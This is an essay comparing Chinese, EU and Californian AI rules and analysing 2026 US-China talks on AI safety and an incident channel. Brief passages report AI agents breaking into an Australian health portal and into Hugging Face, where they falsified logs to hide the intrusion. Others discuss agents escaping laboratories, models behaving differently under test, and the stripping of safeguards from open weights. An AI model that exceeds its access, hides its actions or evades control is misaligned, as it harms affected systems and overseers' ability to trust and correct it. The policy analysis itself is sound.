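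Developers abroad can undo some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions on some 300 censored topics. Because the model's weights are public, others can also strip out safeguards against malware or weapons, and nobody can recall the copies. Zhao noted in the Indian Express interview that releasing a model's weights may not count as providing a service to the public under Chinese rules. The rules that shape the model may therefore not apply to what happens after its release.

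How much political influence spreads this way depends on how people use the models. A programmer who has a Chinese model fix a website will rarely see its answers about Tiananmen Square, but a school that builds a history tutor on it might. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) sensibly urges policymakers to study how people deploy these models before acting.

Some American politicians want to act sooner. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that called American companies' adoption of Chinese models a security risk. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among those companies. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.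 That would limit the government's exposure but would not help users in countries where a free Chinese model is the best one available.

Beijing is also worried about open models. According to RANE, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 is almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Chinese officials met AI companies in the summer of 2026 to discuss licensing or export restrictions. By late October China had new AI export controls, though Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases. These controls show that Beijing will restrict models because of their capabilities, in addition to the content they produce.

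### Is the gap narrowing?

On 6 December 2026 China's police ministry published the results of a year of inspections of filed and registered AI services. According to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), most operators still focused their protective resources on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over how data and model outputs were used. More than 60 per cent of the companies had problems with training data, and over 200 services had not complied with China's basic cybersecurity scheme. The police also warned that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety.

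That is close to what foreign critics say, and it comes from a ministry that has no reason to play down content control. It is also evidence of change, because the police were checking for weak passwords, exposed data and attacks that hijack a model through its prompts. But the published findings did not cover biological weapons or models that evade human control.

China still enforces content control, including rules that protect the party, more firmly than its other AI rules. Enforcement is catching up for cybersecurity and for agents that the public uses, but hardly at all for dangerous models inside laboratories. Europe has the strongest written powers over severe risks but has not yet shown that it will use them. The United States mostly leaves political speech by public chatbots alone, and its toughest action on a severe risk was a temporary export control.

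The mandatory agent standard will be the next good test for China. Its drafters could set a pass mark for how reliably agents stop when a user tells them to, just as the filing standard sets one for acceptable answers. It would mean even more if regulators then delayed a popular agent that failed.

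## Rules that serve both public protection and information control

Suppose someone posts an AI-made video of a bridge collapse that never happened. A label on the video can prevent a panic. If AI-made videos must also contain a number that can be traced to the person who made them, police can use it to find a hoaxer or someone who made fun of the mayor.

These rules are the hardest to classify because a government may want both public protection and information control, while the text of the rule mentions only protection. The main examples are labels on AI content, registers of algorithms, rules for companion chatbots and bans on manipulation. Most American rules on these subjects are state laws, so this section usually uses California as the American example.

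### Visible and hidden labels

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label. A visible label is one that people can see or hear, such as a line of text, a spoken notice in an audio clip or a mark on a video's opening screen. A hidden label is stored in the file's metadata, where software can read it. According to AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the hidden label identifies the content as synthetic and includes the AI service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

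When a user uploads the file to a video site, the site has to check the metadata for a hidden label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user reports using AI, it tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If the user reports nothing but the site detects traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated. In all three cases, the site adds its name or code and a reference number to the file.

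*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* traces this two-layer design to China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media. The 2025 measures extended the design to anything made with AI. China published a mandatory national standard on labelling methods at almost the same time, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

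The EU's version is Article 50 of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI have had to mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial, and older systems had to comply by 2 December. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, though the requirements are lighter for satire and art. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). A newspaper that edits an AI draft and takes responsibility for it therefore needs no label. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a voluntary code, separate from the one for general-purpose models, that combines digitally signed metadata with invisible watermarks.

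California relies almost entirely on hidden labels. Its AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and by the end of September the state had rewritten it through SB 1000. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), companies no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must embed hidden ones in images, video and audio as far as technically feasible. The hidden labels record the company, the AI system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier.

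The three systems have much in common. The experts who led the European work on marking said their rules aligned with California's and that the California law had helped them negotiate, according to EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). People everywhere want to know whether a video is real, so the basic duty to label AI content reflects a shared concern.

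### Can a hidden label identify the speaker?

None of the three laws requires a hidden label to contain the user's name. China's reference number and California's unique identifier both identify a piece of content. Someone who has only one of these codes can't tell who generated the content, but the provider that assigned it may be able to look up the user.

In China, a company can often trace a file's reference number to a person. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the deep synthesis rules require companies to verify users' real identities. The company then needs only a record of which account produced which file. China's Cybersecurity Law requires it to help the police and state security, who don't need a judge's permission to ask. A user may request a copy without a visible label, but the company must then keep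 logs for at least six months. Those logs would be of little use unless they showed who received the copy.

California's law, by contrast, protects users' privacy. Companies must give everyone a free tool for checking whether their AI made a file, and the tool generally can't reveal personal information without that person's consent. A company can't identify users to the police if it doesn't know who they are, and SB 1000 also forbids companies from making people provide more personal information than compliance strictly requires before they can use the AI system.

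But this protection has limits. Most people use AI through an account with an email address or a credit card, and a prosecutor with a court order could ask for the account behind an identifier. The EIN Presswire announcement also promised that consumers could find out, "in many cases, who created" AI content. From 2028 new cameras and phones will embed information about where footage comes from, and AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) says they will do so by default. Someone who films police violence may not want the file to show when and where she filmed it.

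Article 50 is the least intrusive of the three on this point because it requires only that software be able to detect that the content is artificial. It doesn't require a number for each file.

Hidden labels are also easier to remove than the laws imply. C2PA is the leading technical standard for recording where a file came from, and TechInformed reports that the group behind it acknowledges that people can strip out the metadata. Invisible watermarks help software recover a lost label. China prohibits maliciously removing labels and supplying tools to do so, but a swindler who is already breaking the law has little reason to obey. Labels therefore work best on people who aren't trying to hide, including those who post political satire and leave the label on.

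The rules' stated purposes don't establish whether public protection or information control matters more. The 2022 *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, translated by DigiChina, aimed to promote socialist values and safeguard national security. The labelling measures omit both aims and list only healthy AI development, people's lawful rights and the public interest. Taken alone, the measures read like consumer protection, but other laws link content to the speaker.

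### Which algorithms a government wants to know about

China has kept a register of algorithms since March 2022, when its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. These algorithms choose which videos, news or products a person sees. A company must register if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that also appears in the later Interim Measures. Under rules from 2018, the phrase covers forums, chat groups, live streams, short videos and anything else that lets the public express opinions or could move people to take a particular action.

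A company must file within ten working days of launching a service. The filing describes the service and the type of algorithm, and includes a self-assessment and a summary for publication. Everything except the summary is visible only to the regulator.

The same rules also contain protections for consumers and workers. Users can switch off personalised recommendations. Online shops may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices, and delivery companies must protect drivers' pay and rest when software assigns their orders. These duties apply whether or not a company has to register, so they don't explain why the register covers only services that can influence public opinion.

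The EU created its database to address a different concern. It will list "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit, and life and health insurance. According to Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026), the EU postponed the registration requirement and the Act's other rules for these systems to December 2027 because national authorities and technical standards weren't ready.

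The EU, for example, treats software that triages emergency patients as high-risk, because ranking them badly could kill people. China wouldn't require that software to be registered, because patients don't use it to express opinions. A short-video app has to be registered in China, but the EU's database leaves it out.

However, the EU is also concerned about algorithms that sway the public. It classifies as high-risk those AI systems intended to influence how people vote, and the largest platforms already have duties under the Digital Services Act. Europe's database is also least open where the state uses the AI. It lists systems for policing, migration and border control in a section that only the authorities can read, so an asylum seeker can't look up the software that assesses her.

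US federal agencies publish lists of their own AI uses, with exceptions for national security, but the United States has no general register of companies' algorithms. Citizens can use the agency lists to learn about the government's use of AI, whereas China's register mostly gives the government information about companies.

### Companion chatbots and children

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or relative and keep information about the user between conversations. China's rules for them took effect on 15 July 2026, three months after the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued them. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality to provide lasting emotional interaction. Customer service and homework tools are exempt unless they also provide this kind of interaction.

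California acted first with SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires companies to have a plan for preventing chatbots from producing content about suicide and for referring users in crisis to a hotline. In September 2026 Newsom signed a much stricter law for children, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI supported SB 1119, most of whose requirements take effect in July 2027.

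The table separates the clauses that protect users from those on values and politics. The last column applies the three sorting questions.

| Subject | China | California | Kind of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | No encouragement; company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Crisis plan and hotline referrals for everyone; further duties for children | Shared |
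| Emotional dependence | No excessive flattery that causes dependence; reminder every two hours | For children, a default limit of one hour at a time and two hours a day | Shared |
| Romance with minors | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18 | Measures to stop chatbots expressing romantic interest in children | Shared |
| Rumours and "group confrontation" | Banned | No such clause | Mixed |
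| Subversion and "historical nihilism" | Banned | No such clause | Regime-specific |
| Training data | Must fit socialist values | No such clause | Regime-specific |

California and China closely agree on protecting chatbot users. Both governments worry that chatbots will flatter lonely teenagers to keep them talking. In California, Adam's Law also requires companies to try to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious or pressing children to buy things to keep the relationship going, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). China gives adults more protection than California does, including a right to leave a conversation without the chatbot trying to prolong it.

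The political clauses could still affect how a chatbot comforts users. "Historical nihilism" is the party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. If a user wanted to talk about a grandfather who starved in the famine of 1959 to 1961, a Chinese companion chatbot could console her but might have to avoid explaining what caused the famine.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compares China's draft rules with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave users to decide for themselves, except in emergencies such as suicide, while China recognises that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the design. This contrast fits SB 243 well, but Adam's Law has made it out of date, because a state that limits flattery and sets a daily time limit is treating children as vulnerable.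 The remaining differences are which values the rules protect and whether they cover adults.

Xin's own principles for companion chatbots, given in the Legal Affairs Reference interview *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), also contain no party doctrine. They are transparency, doing good and avoiding harm, privacy, safety and accountability.

The EU has no law specifically for companion chatbots. Like other chatbots, they must disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, and the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age also applies to them. Privacy regulators acted first. Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, partly because the app had no real age checks, and fined its developer €5 million in 2025.

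### Manipulation of a person or of the public

The EU ban on manipulation in Article 5 protects a person's ability to choose. A deceptive AI system that is likely to cause harm breaks the ban only if it also noticeably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. For example, a lending app could break the ban by inventing messages from a debtor's friends to push him into a ruinous loan. The article would allow an honest advertisement for the same loan.

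China's rules on recommendation algorithms ban companies from using fake accounts, fake likes or rigged trending lists to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Fake accounts are a concern in most democracies too. But most political speech is meant to influence public opinion, and under these rules the state decides which influence is improper.

China's companion rules also protect the individual, which blurs the contrast between free choice and public order. They forbid chatbots to use emotional manipulation "or other means" to induce unreasonable decisions that harm a user's lawful interests. A European regulator could have written a similar rule, but probably without the word "unreasonable". Suppose a chatbot gives a woman accurate information and she quits a secure job to campaign against a local polluter. Her decision would be an informed one under the European test, but a Chinese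 official could call it unreasonable and say that losing her salary harmed her.

In Europe, the Code of Practice and the Digital Services Act also address risks to the public as a whole. American law is narrower. Texas, for instance, bans AI deliberately designed to incite self-harm, violence or crime. A general ban on swaying public opinion would probably fail under the First Amendment.

A good way to tell these rules apart is to ask whether an accurate statement, made openly, could break them. Such a statement couldn't break Article 5, because accurate information helps people make informed decisions, but it could easily break China's ban on inciting "group confrontation". For example, a chatbot could break the ban by correctly telling construction workers that their employer had paid everyone except them.

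### The rules side by side

| Rule | Main purpose | Trigger | Who gets the data | Remedy for the citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, labels | Prevent deception; make content traceable | Making or hosting AI content | Platforms read labels; police can ask companies who made a file | Complaint to the platform or regulator |
| EU, labels | Prevent deception | Making AI content; publishing deepfakes | Detection software; no record of users required | Complaint to a national authority |
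| California, labels | Let people check where content comes from | Making images, video or audio with public AI | Anyone, through a free tool that generally hides personal data | None of their own; public lawyers can sue |
| China, algorithm register | Oversee influential services | Power over opinion or crowds | Regulator; public sees a summary | Complaint to the company or regulator |
| EU, high-risk database | Protect health, safety and rights | Use in a sensitive area | Public, except for police and border systems | Complaint; explanation of some decisions |
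| China, companions | Protect users; uphold official values | Lasting emotional interaction | Company; regulator sees safety reports; guardian or emergency contact in a crisis | Complaint to the company |
| California, companions | Protect users, especially children | Ability to sustain a relationship | Company; parents; state gets crisis figures without names | Lawsuit for damages |
| EU, manipulation | Protect free choice | Deception, a distorted choice and likely harm | No special access | Complaint; court action under national law |
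| China, manipulation of opinion | Protect public order | Fake accounts or rigged rankings that influence opinion | Regulator | Complaint to the company or regulator |

The last two columns distinguish the systems better than the stated purposes do. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) bars companies from including users' personal information in their annual reports to the state and lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation. China's companion rules require companies to handle complaints and report the result, but they create no new right to sue. If a user comes to harm, the company faces a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which goes to the state rather than the family.

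Chinese users can still sue under general civil law, and they have won privacy and reputation cases against private companies. They are much less likely to win against an official who orders a company to identify them.

### One change that would reclassify a clause

Small changes in wording can move a clause from one kind of concern to the other. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Clause | Single change | Result |
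|---|---|---|
| China's reference number for AI content | Police need a court order, available only for fraud and other serious crimes | Mixed becomes shared |
| California's unique identifier | Companies must verify and store every user's legal name | Shared becomes mixed |
| China's trigger for registering algorithms | "Affects jobs, loans or medical care" replaces power over opinion | Mixed becomes shared |
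| EU ban on manipulation | "Harm to social stability" replaces significant harm to people | Shared becomes mixed |
| China's duty to contact someone in a crisis | Company must also alert the police to "extreme opinions" | Shared becomes regime-specific |

The change to China's reference number works only if the courts are independent, because a judge who approves every police request adds little more than paperwork. The new trigger for the register would have a greater effect, because the officials who run it would receive files on hospital software instead of discussion forums.

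### Where the sorting gives no clean answer

Sorting clause by clause fails when two clauses are harmless separately but not together. A reference number helps a platform confirm that a video is fake, and a real-name check helps police catch someone who uses AI to impersonate a bank. Each would pass the sorting questions, but together they can end anonymity for anyone who uses AI to make a political joke. The analysis therefore has to cover every step that links a file to a person, even when those steps fall under several laws.

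Democracies can also adopt such rules. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. The rule was meant to reduce online abuse, an aim shared across political systems. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012 because it judged that the restriction on free speech outweighed that aim.

Age checks have the same problem. To give children a safer chatbot, a company needs some idea of which users are children. But if it checks identity documents, it can connect a person's legal name to their private conversations. California lets companies avoid this by giving every user the protections meant for children. China tells companies to identify minors while respecting privacy, but doesn't specify how.

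Crisis detection may be the hardest case because it depends on monitoring intimate conversations. A company can contact a suicidal user's mother only if its software looks for signs of despair. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of China's companion rules (2026) contains no duty to report users in crisis to the police. The rules also bar companies from sharing conversations with third parties without clear consent, except where the law provides otherwise. Under that exception, the police can use another law to request the conversations.

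## Whether rival governments can cooperate on shared risks alone

If shared concerns can be separated from other disputes, governments that distrust each other should be able to act on them together while still fighting over chips, censorship and Taiwan. This is a harder test than comparing documents, because a government can name a risk for its own reasons, but an alarm system between two countries needs both to take part. In 2026 the United States and China began trying to build such a system for AI.

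### Agreements before 2026

In November 2023, China, Saudi Arabia, the United States, 25 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it, and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration requires no specific action, so it is evidence only that these governments could agree on which dangers to name.

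The UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions by consensus in 2024. The United States drafted the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. China drafted the second, on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, and the United States supported it. Both leave out military uses. The American text calls on governments to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. China could support it without changing anything in Xinjiang, because such resolutions aren't binding and each government judges its own systems.

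The most specific agreement came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. The agreement included no way to verify compliance.

### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new government talks on AI safety. Two months later they had announced few details, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

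Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng then led a first session in New York. It was part of a round of trade talks, and China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would also go through the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden's officials had met Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in 2024, so the session was a first only for the Trump administration.

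A few days later, Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry's summary are nearly identical on both points. The two governments differed in what they called the technology and in what their officials said alongside the texts.

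| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Yes, with no definition of an incident | Yes, with no definition of an incident |
| Work planned for November | Bessent: testing models before release, keeping human judgement in command | No specific areas in the public summary |
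| Best forum for global rules | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" | The United Nations |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Beijing kept using "artificial intelligence". This difference matters less than the one in the last row, because there the two governments want the dialogue to lead to different outcomes. When asked whether the dialogue was enough for global AI governance, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

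The leaders' remarks also differed. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI's development must always stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### What November produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

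The next day Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule would require human involvement in every drone strike, while the second would let a drone choose its own target in a small enough operation.

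No written statement from the talks contains either rule, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account says that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but doesn't mention the military. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation in advance. How much the rule restricts militaries depends on the answer. Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target that the Lavender system proposed, and even that would satisfy a rule that requires only human involvement.

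Both sides had confirmed that the dialogue would meet on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 5 December no public account had appeared, so it is unclear whether the session took place or what it produced. The day before, Beijing had accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain" with its chip controls, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

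The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened those controls, and Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. This modestly supports the view that rivals can treat shared risks separately from their rivalry. But so far the two governments have only kept talking, and neither has had to give anything up.

### What a working incident channel needs

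If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company's network, it would look to Beijing like an attack by American intelligence. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, writing that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

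The laboratory has to tell its own government before a warning can reach Beijing in time. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The American rules are limited, and the 15 days that California's SB 53 normally allows are far too long. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule mainly covers operators under attack rather than laboratories whose own models carry out an attack.

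Even a US ally can be slow to learn of an incident involving an American company's AI. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). A hotline between governments would not have helped, because the US government did not know about the incident and so could not have reported it.

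Officials then need to define an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the definition would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Her colleague Kyle Chan would start with the harm caused, and expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

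Political concerns could also enter the channel through the definition of an incident. China's minister of state security put AI-written political rumours first among the risks of AI. If such posts counted as an incident, Beijing could use the channel to ask for help identifying its critics abroad. Chan's definition would prevent this because a political rumour doesn't cause the kind of harm it covers, such as shutting down a hospital. The three sorting questions are therefore useful before anyone drafts a rule.

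The threshold for alerts is a separate decision. If it is too low, officials will get so many alerts about minor glitches that they stop reading them, and if it is too high, they will hear nothing until the damage is public. Sisson thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly. For less extreme cases, no one has published a number of victims, a sum of money or a type of system that would trigger a call.

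The channel also needs people to answer it, but public statements don't cover who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. The choice matters especially on the Chinese side, because if the CAC ran the desk, American officials would be sending reports to China's censor. Putting He Lifeng in charge avoids that at the top, but the dialogue's technical staff may still come from the CAC.

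Even a well-staffed desk may lack evidence that the other side will believe. VOA reports that the nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. An American official would want to show Beijing those logs to prove that nobody had ordered the attack.

### Proposals for the next rounds

Several proposals begin with terminology. Liu Chong, a Chinese security analyst, has suggested that the two countries develop a shared vocabulary for AI risks. This would help with the ambiguity of *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", so a "safety incident" could be a chatbot giving a politically sensitive answer or an AI agent escaping human control. A useful glossary would define specific events, such as a model copying itself to an outside server without permission, and avoid the word "safety" where possible.

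Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out a fuller agenda after speaking to people involved in the talks. Both sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The last item is the most ambitious in any of the proposals. It is also surprising from state media, given how often Chinese officials have hidden bad news, and Beijing may not be willing to sign it.

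American analysts mostly want to start small. Chan proposes "selective sharing", in which each side first shares limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and then more as trust grows. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests exchanges between engineers on measuring loss-of-control risks, testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and building secure sandboxes (sealed test environments). James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a model because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for it. He would work on standards, principles and guidelines instead. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports all three views.

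In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese outlet Caixin, legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) would have the US-China talks move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has also mentioned testing before release. Such testing may be the hardest subject to keep clear of politics, because China's filing assessment tests chatbots for political content. If American officials agreed to "exchange best practices" on testing without naming the risks, they could end up discussing how to make a chatbot refuse questions.

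Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He may be right about binding rules, but his view seems too pessimistic about alerts, which don't require either side to slow down.

### What the agenda leaves out

Neither government's text mentions political speech or surveillance of citizens. The Straits Times lists mass surveillance among potential flashpoints, but nothing public suggests that either side has raised it in the dialogue. Washington has not asked China to stop censoring its chatbots, and Beijing has apparently not asked for help against chatbots it considers subversive.

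Supporters of separation can fairly count this as a success, because it is what they recommend. But an agreement on runaway agents does nothing for a Uyghur whom police software has flagged, and an American government that values the talks may become more reluctant to criticise that software. The agreements don't require this silence, but governments often keep quiet to protect a negotiation.

Governments may also struggle to keep talks limited to shared risks. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda ends with deepfakes that damage social trust, and calls for more countries to have a voice. Deepfakes used for fraud would fit a list of shared concerns, but a general discussion of social trust would revive the dispute over who decides what is false.

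At least one other democracy doesn't separate safety from trade as clearly. In November 2026 the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, issued a joint statement with China that supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. The statement also stressed continued dialogue about export controls, according to Elbalad News' Arabic report.

### How safety methods can help a censor

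The main objection to cooperation is that China uses the same tools for safety and censorship, so sharing a better method would help with both. A content filter, for instance, learns from thousands of examples that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Engineers can turn a filter that blocks nerve gas recipes into one that blocks accounts of a famine by replacing the examples.

Steering tools change a model's internal activity. Researchers run a model on pairs of texts, one honest and one deceptive, and measure how the activity of its artificial neurons differs. They can then suppress the pattern they associate with deception while the model writes its answer. If the pairs instead contain praise and criticism of the ruling party, the same steps can suppress criticism. The user may never notice, because the model still answers rather than refusing.

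The most troubling case may be safeguards that survive retraining. Developers want them so that nobody can remove an open-weight model's refusals to help with weapons. But the same safeguards would also block retraining like Perplexity's, which removed political censorship from DeepSeek's R1. The censorship would then be permanent for users in every country.

China needs little foreign help with basic filtering methods, since its engineers already use them and most are in published papers. The danger is that engineers would privately share details such as which tricks still defeat a filter and how to stop them, because Chinese users sometimes rely on those tricks to get a candid answer.

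Cooperation can also leak capabilities, and some former American officials openly want the leaks to go only from China to the United States. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience that talks help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. Such public remarks give Chinese officials a reason to send diplomats instead of engineers.

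*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research in an area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. It identifies verification mechanisms (ways to check compliance with AI agreements) and shared protocols (common procedures for handling AI systems safely) as the areas that seem most suitable for cooperation.

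Their criteria concern national security, so censorship needs a separate assessment. The table ranks areas from least to most useful to a censor, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Area | Use to a censor | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Almost none, if "incident" means physical or economic harm | That a model escaped, and roughly how |
| Verification | Almost none | Where AI chips are and what they run |
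| Sandboxes and shutdown procedures | Little | Weak points in a laboratory's security |
| Tests for loss of control | Little to moderate, since they measure obedience | How capable and reliable a model is |
| Tests for weapons and hacking | Little to moderate, since they also show whether refusals hold | A great deal, since the tests describe dangerous tasks |
| Tools for reading and steering models | High | How the other side's models work inside |
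| Filters, refusal training and permanent safeguards | Very high | Relatively little |

The kinds of cooperation that pose the greatest security risk differ from those that would most help a censor. Tests of AI models for weapons risks would help a censor much less than a better filter would, but they could teach a rival what to try. Filters reveal few military secrets but pose the greatest risk to free speech. Alerts, verification and sandboxes, including Sheehan's proposed exchange on sandboxes, carry fairly little of either risk. Governments could still exchange the results of a weapons test, or confirm that they had run one, without sharing the questions.

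The wording of a joint statement is a greater risk than the legitimacy that critics say talks would give Beijing. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and negotiated over tariffs, soybeans and oil, so a meeting about runaway agents adds little to Beijing's standing. But a joint statement praising "safe" AI could help the CAC present its censorship as international practice. Negotiators can reduce that risk by naming each harm individually.

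### The nuclear precedent and its limits

The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s, after it developed coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech in 1962, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. Such locks also help a dictator control his generals, but the United States evidently thought that was less dangerous than a rogue Soviet launch.

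The alert channel also has a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of certain events, including an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Since that agreement took eight years, the lack of a definition two months after the Washington summit does not prove failure.

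Secretive governments can also accept a duty to report. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Five months later, the Soviet Union signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

But the nuclear analogy fails in several ways. Methods for controlling AI models can also be used for censorship, unlike locks on warheads. Governments owned the warheads, whereas companies own most advanced models and have commercial reasons to keep failures quiet. Models are also harder to count than missiles because they are files that someone can copy. Finally, radiation crosses borders and is recognisable, so hiding Chernobyl soon became pointless, but an escaped AI agent's activity may look like that of any other hacker.

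That resemblance creates a problem the nuclear hotline hardly had, because both governments also hack each other deliberately. Once a channel exists for reporting accidents, a state caught breaking into a foreign network can claim that an AI agent escaped its control. The victim will therefore want proof, such as logs or access to the developer's staff, which is the sort of information each side most wants to protect.

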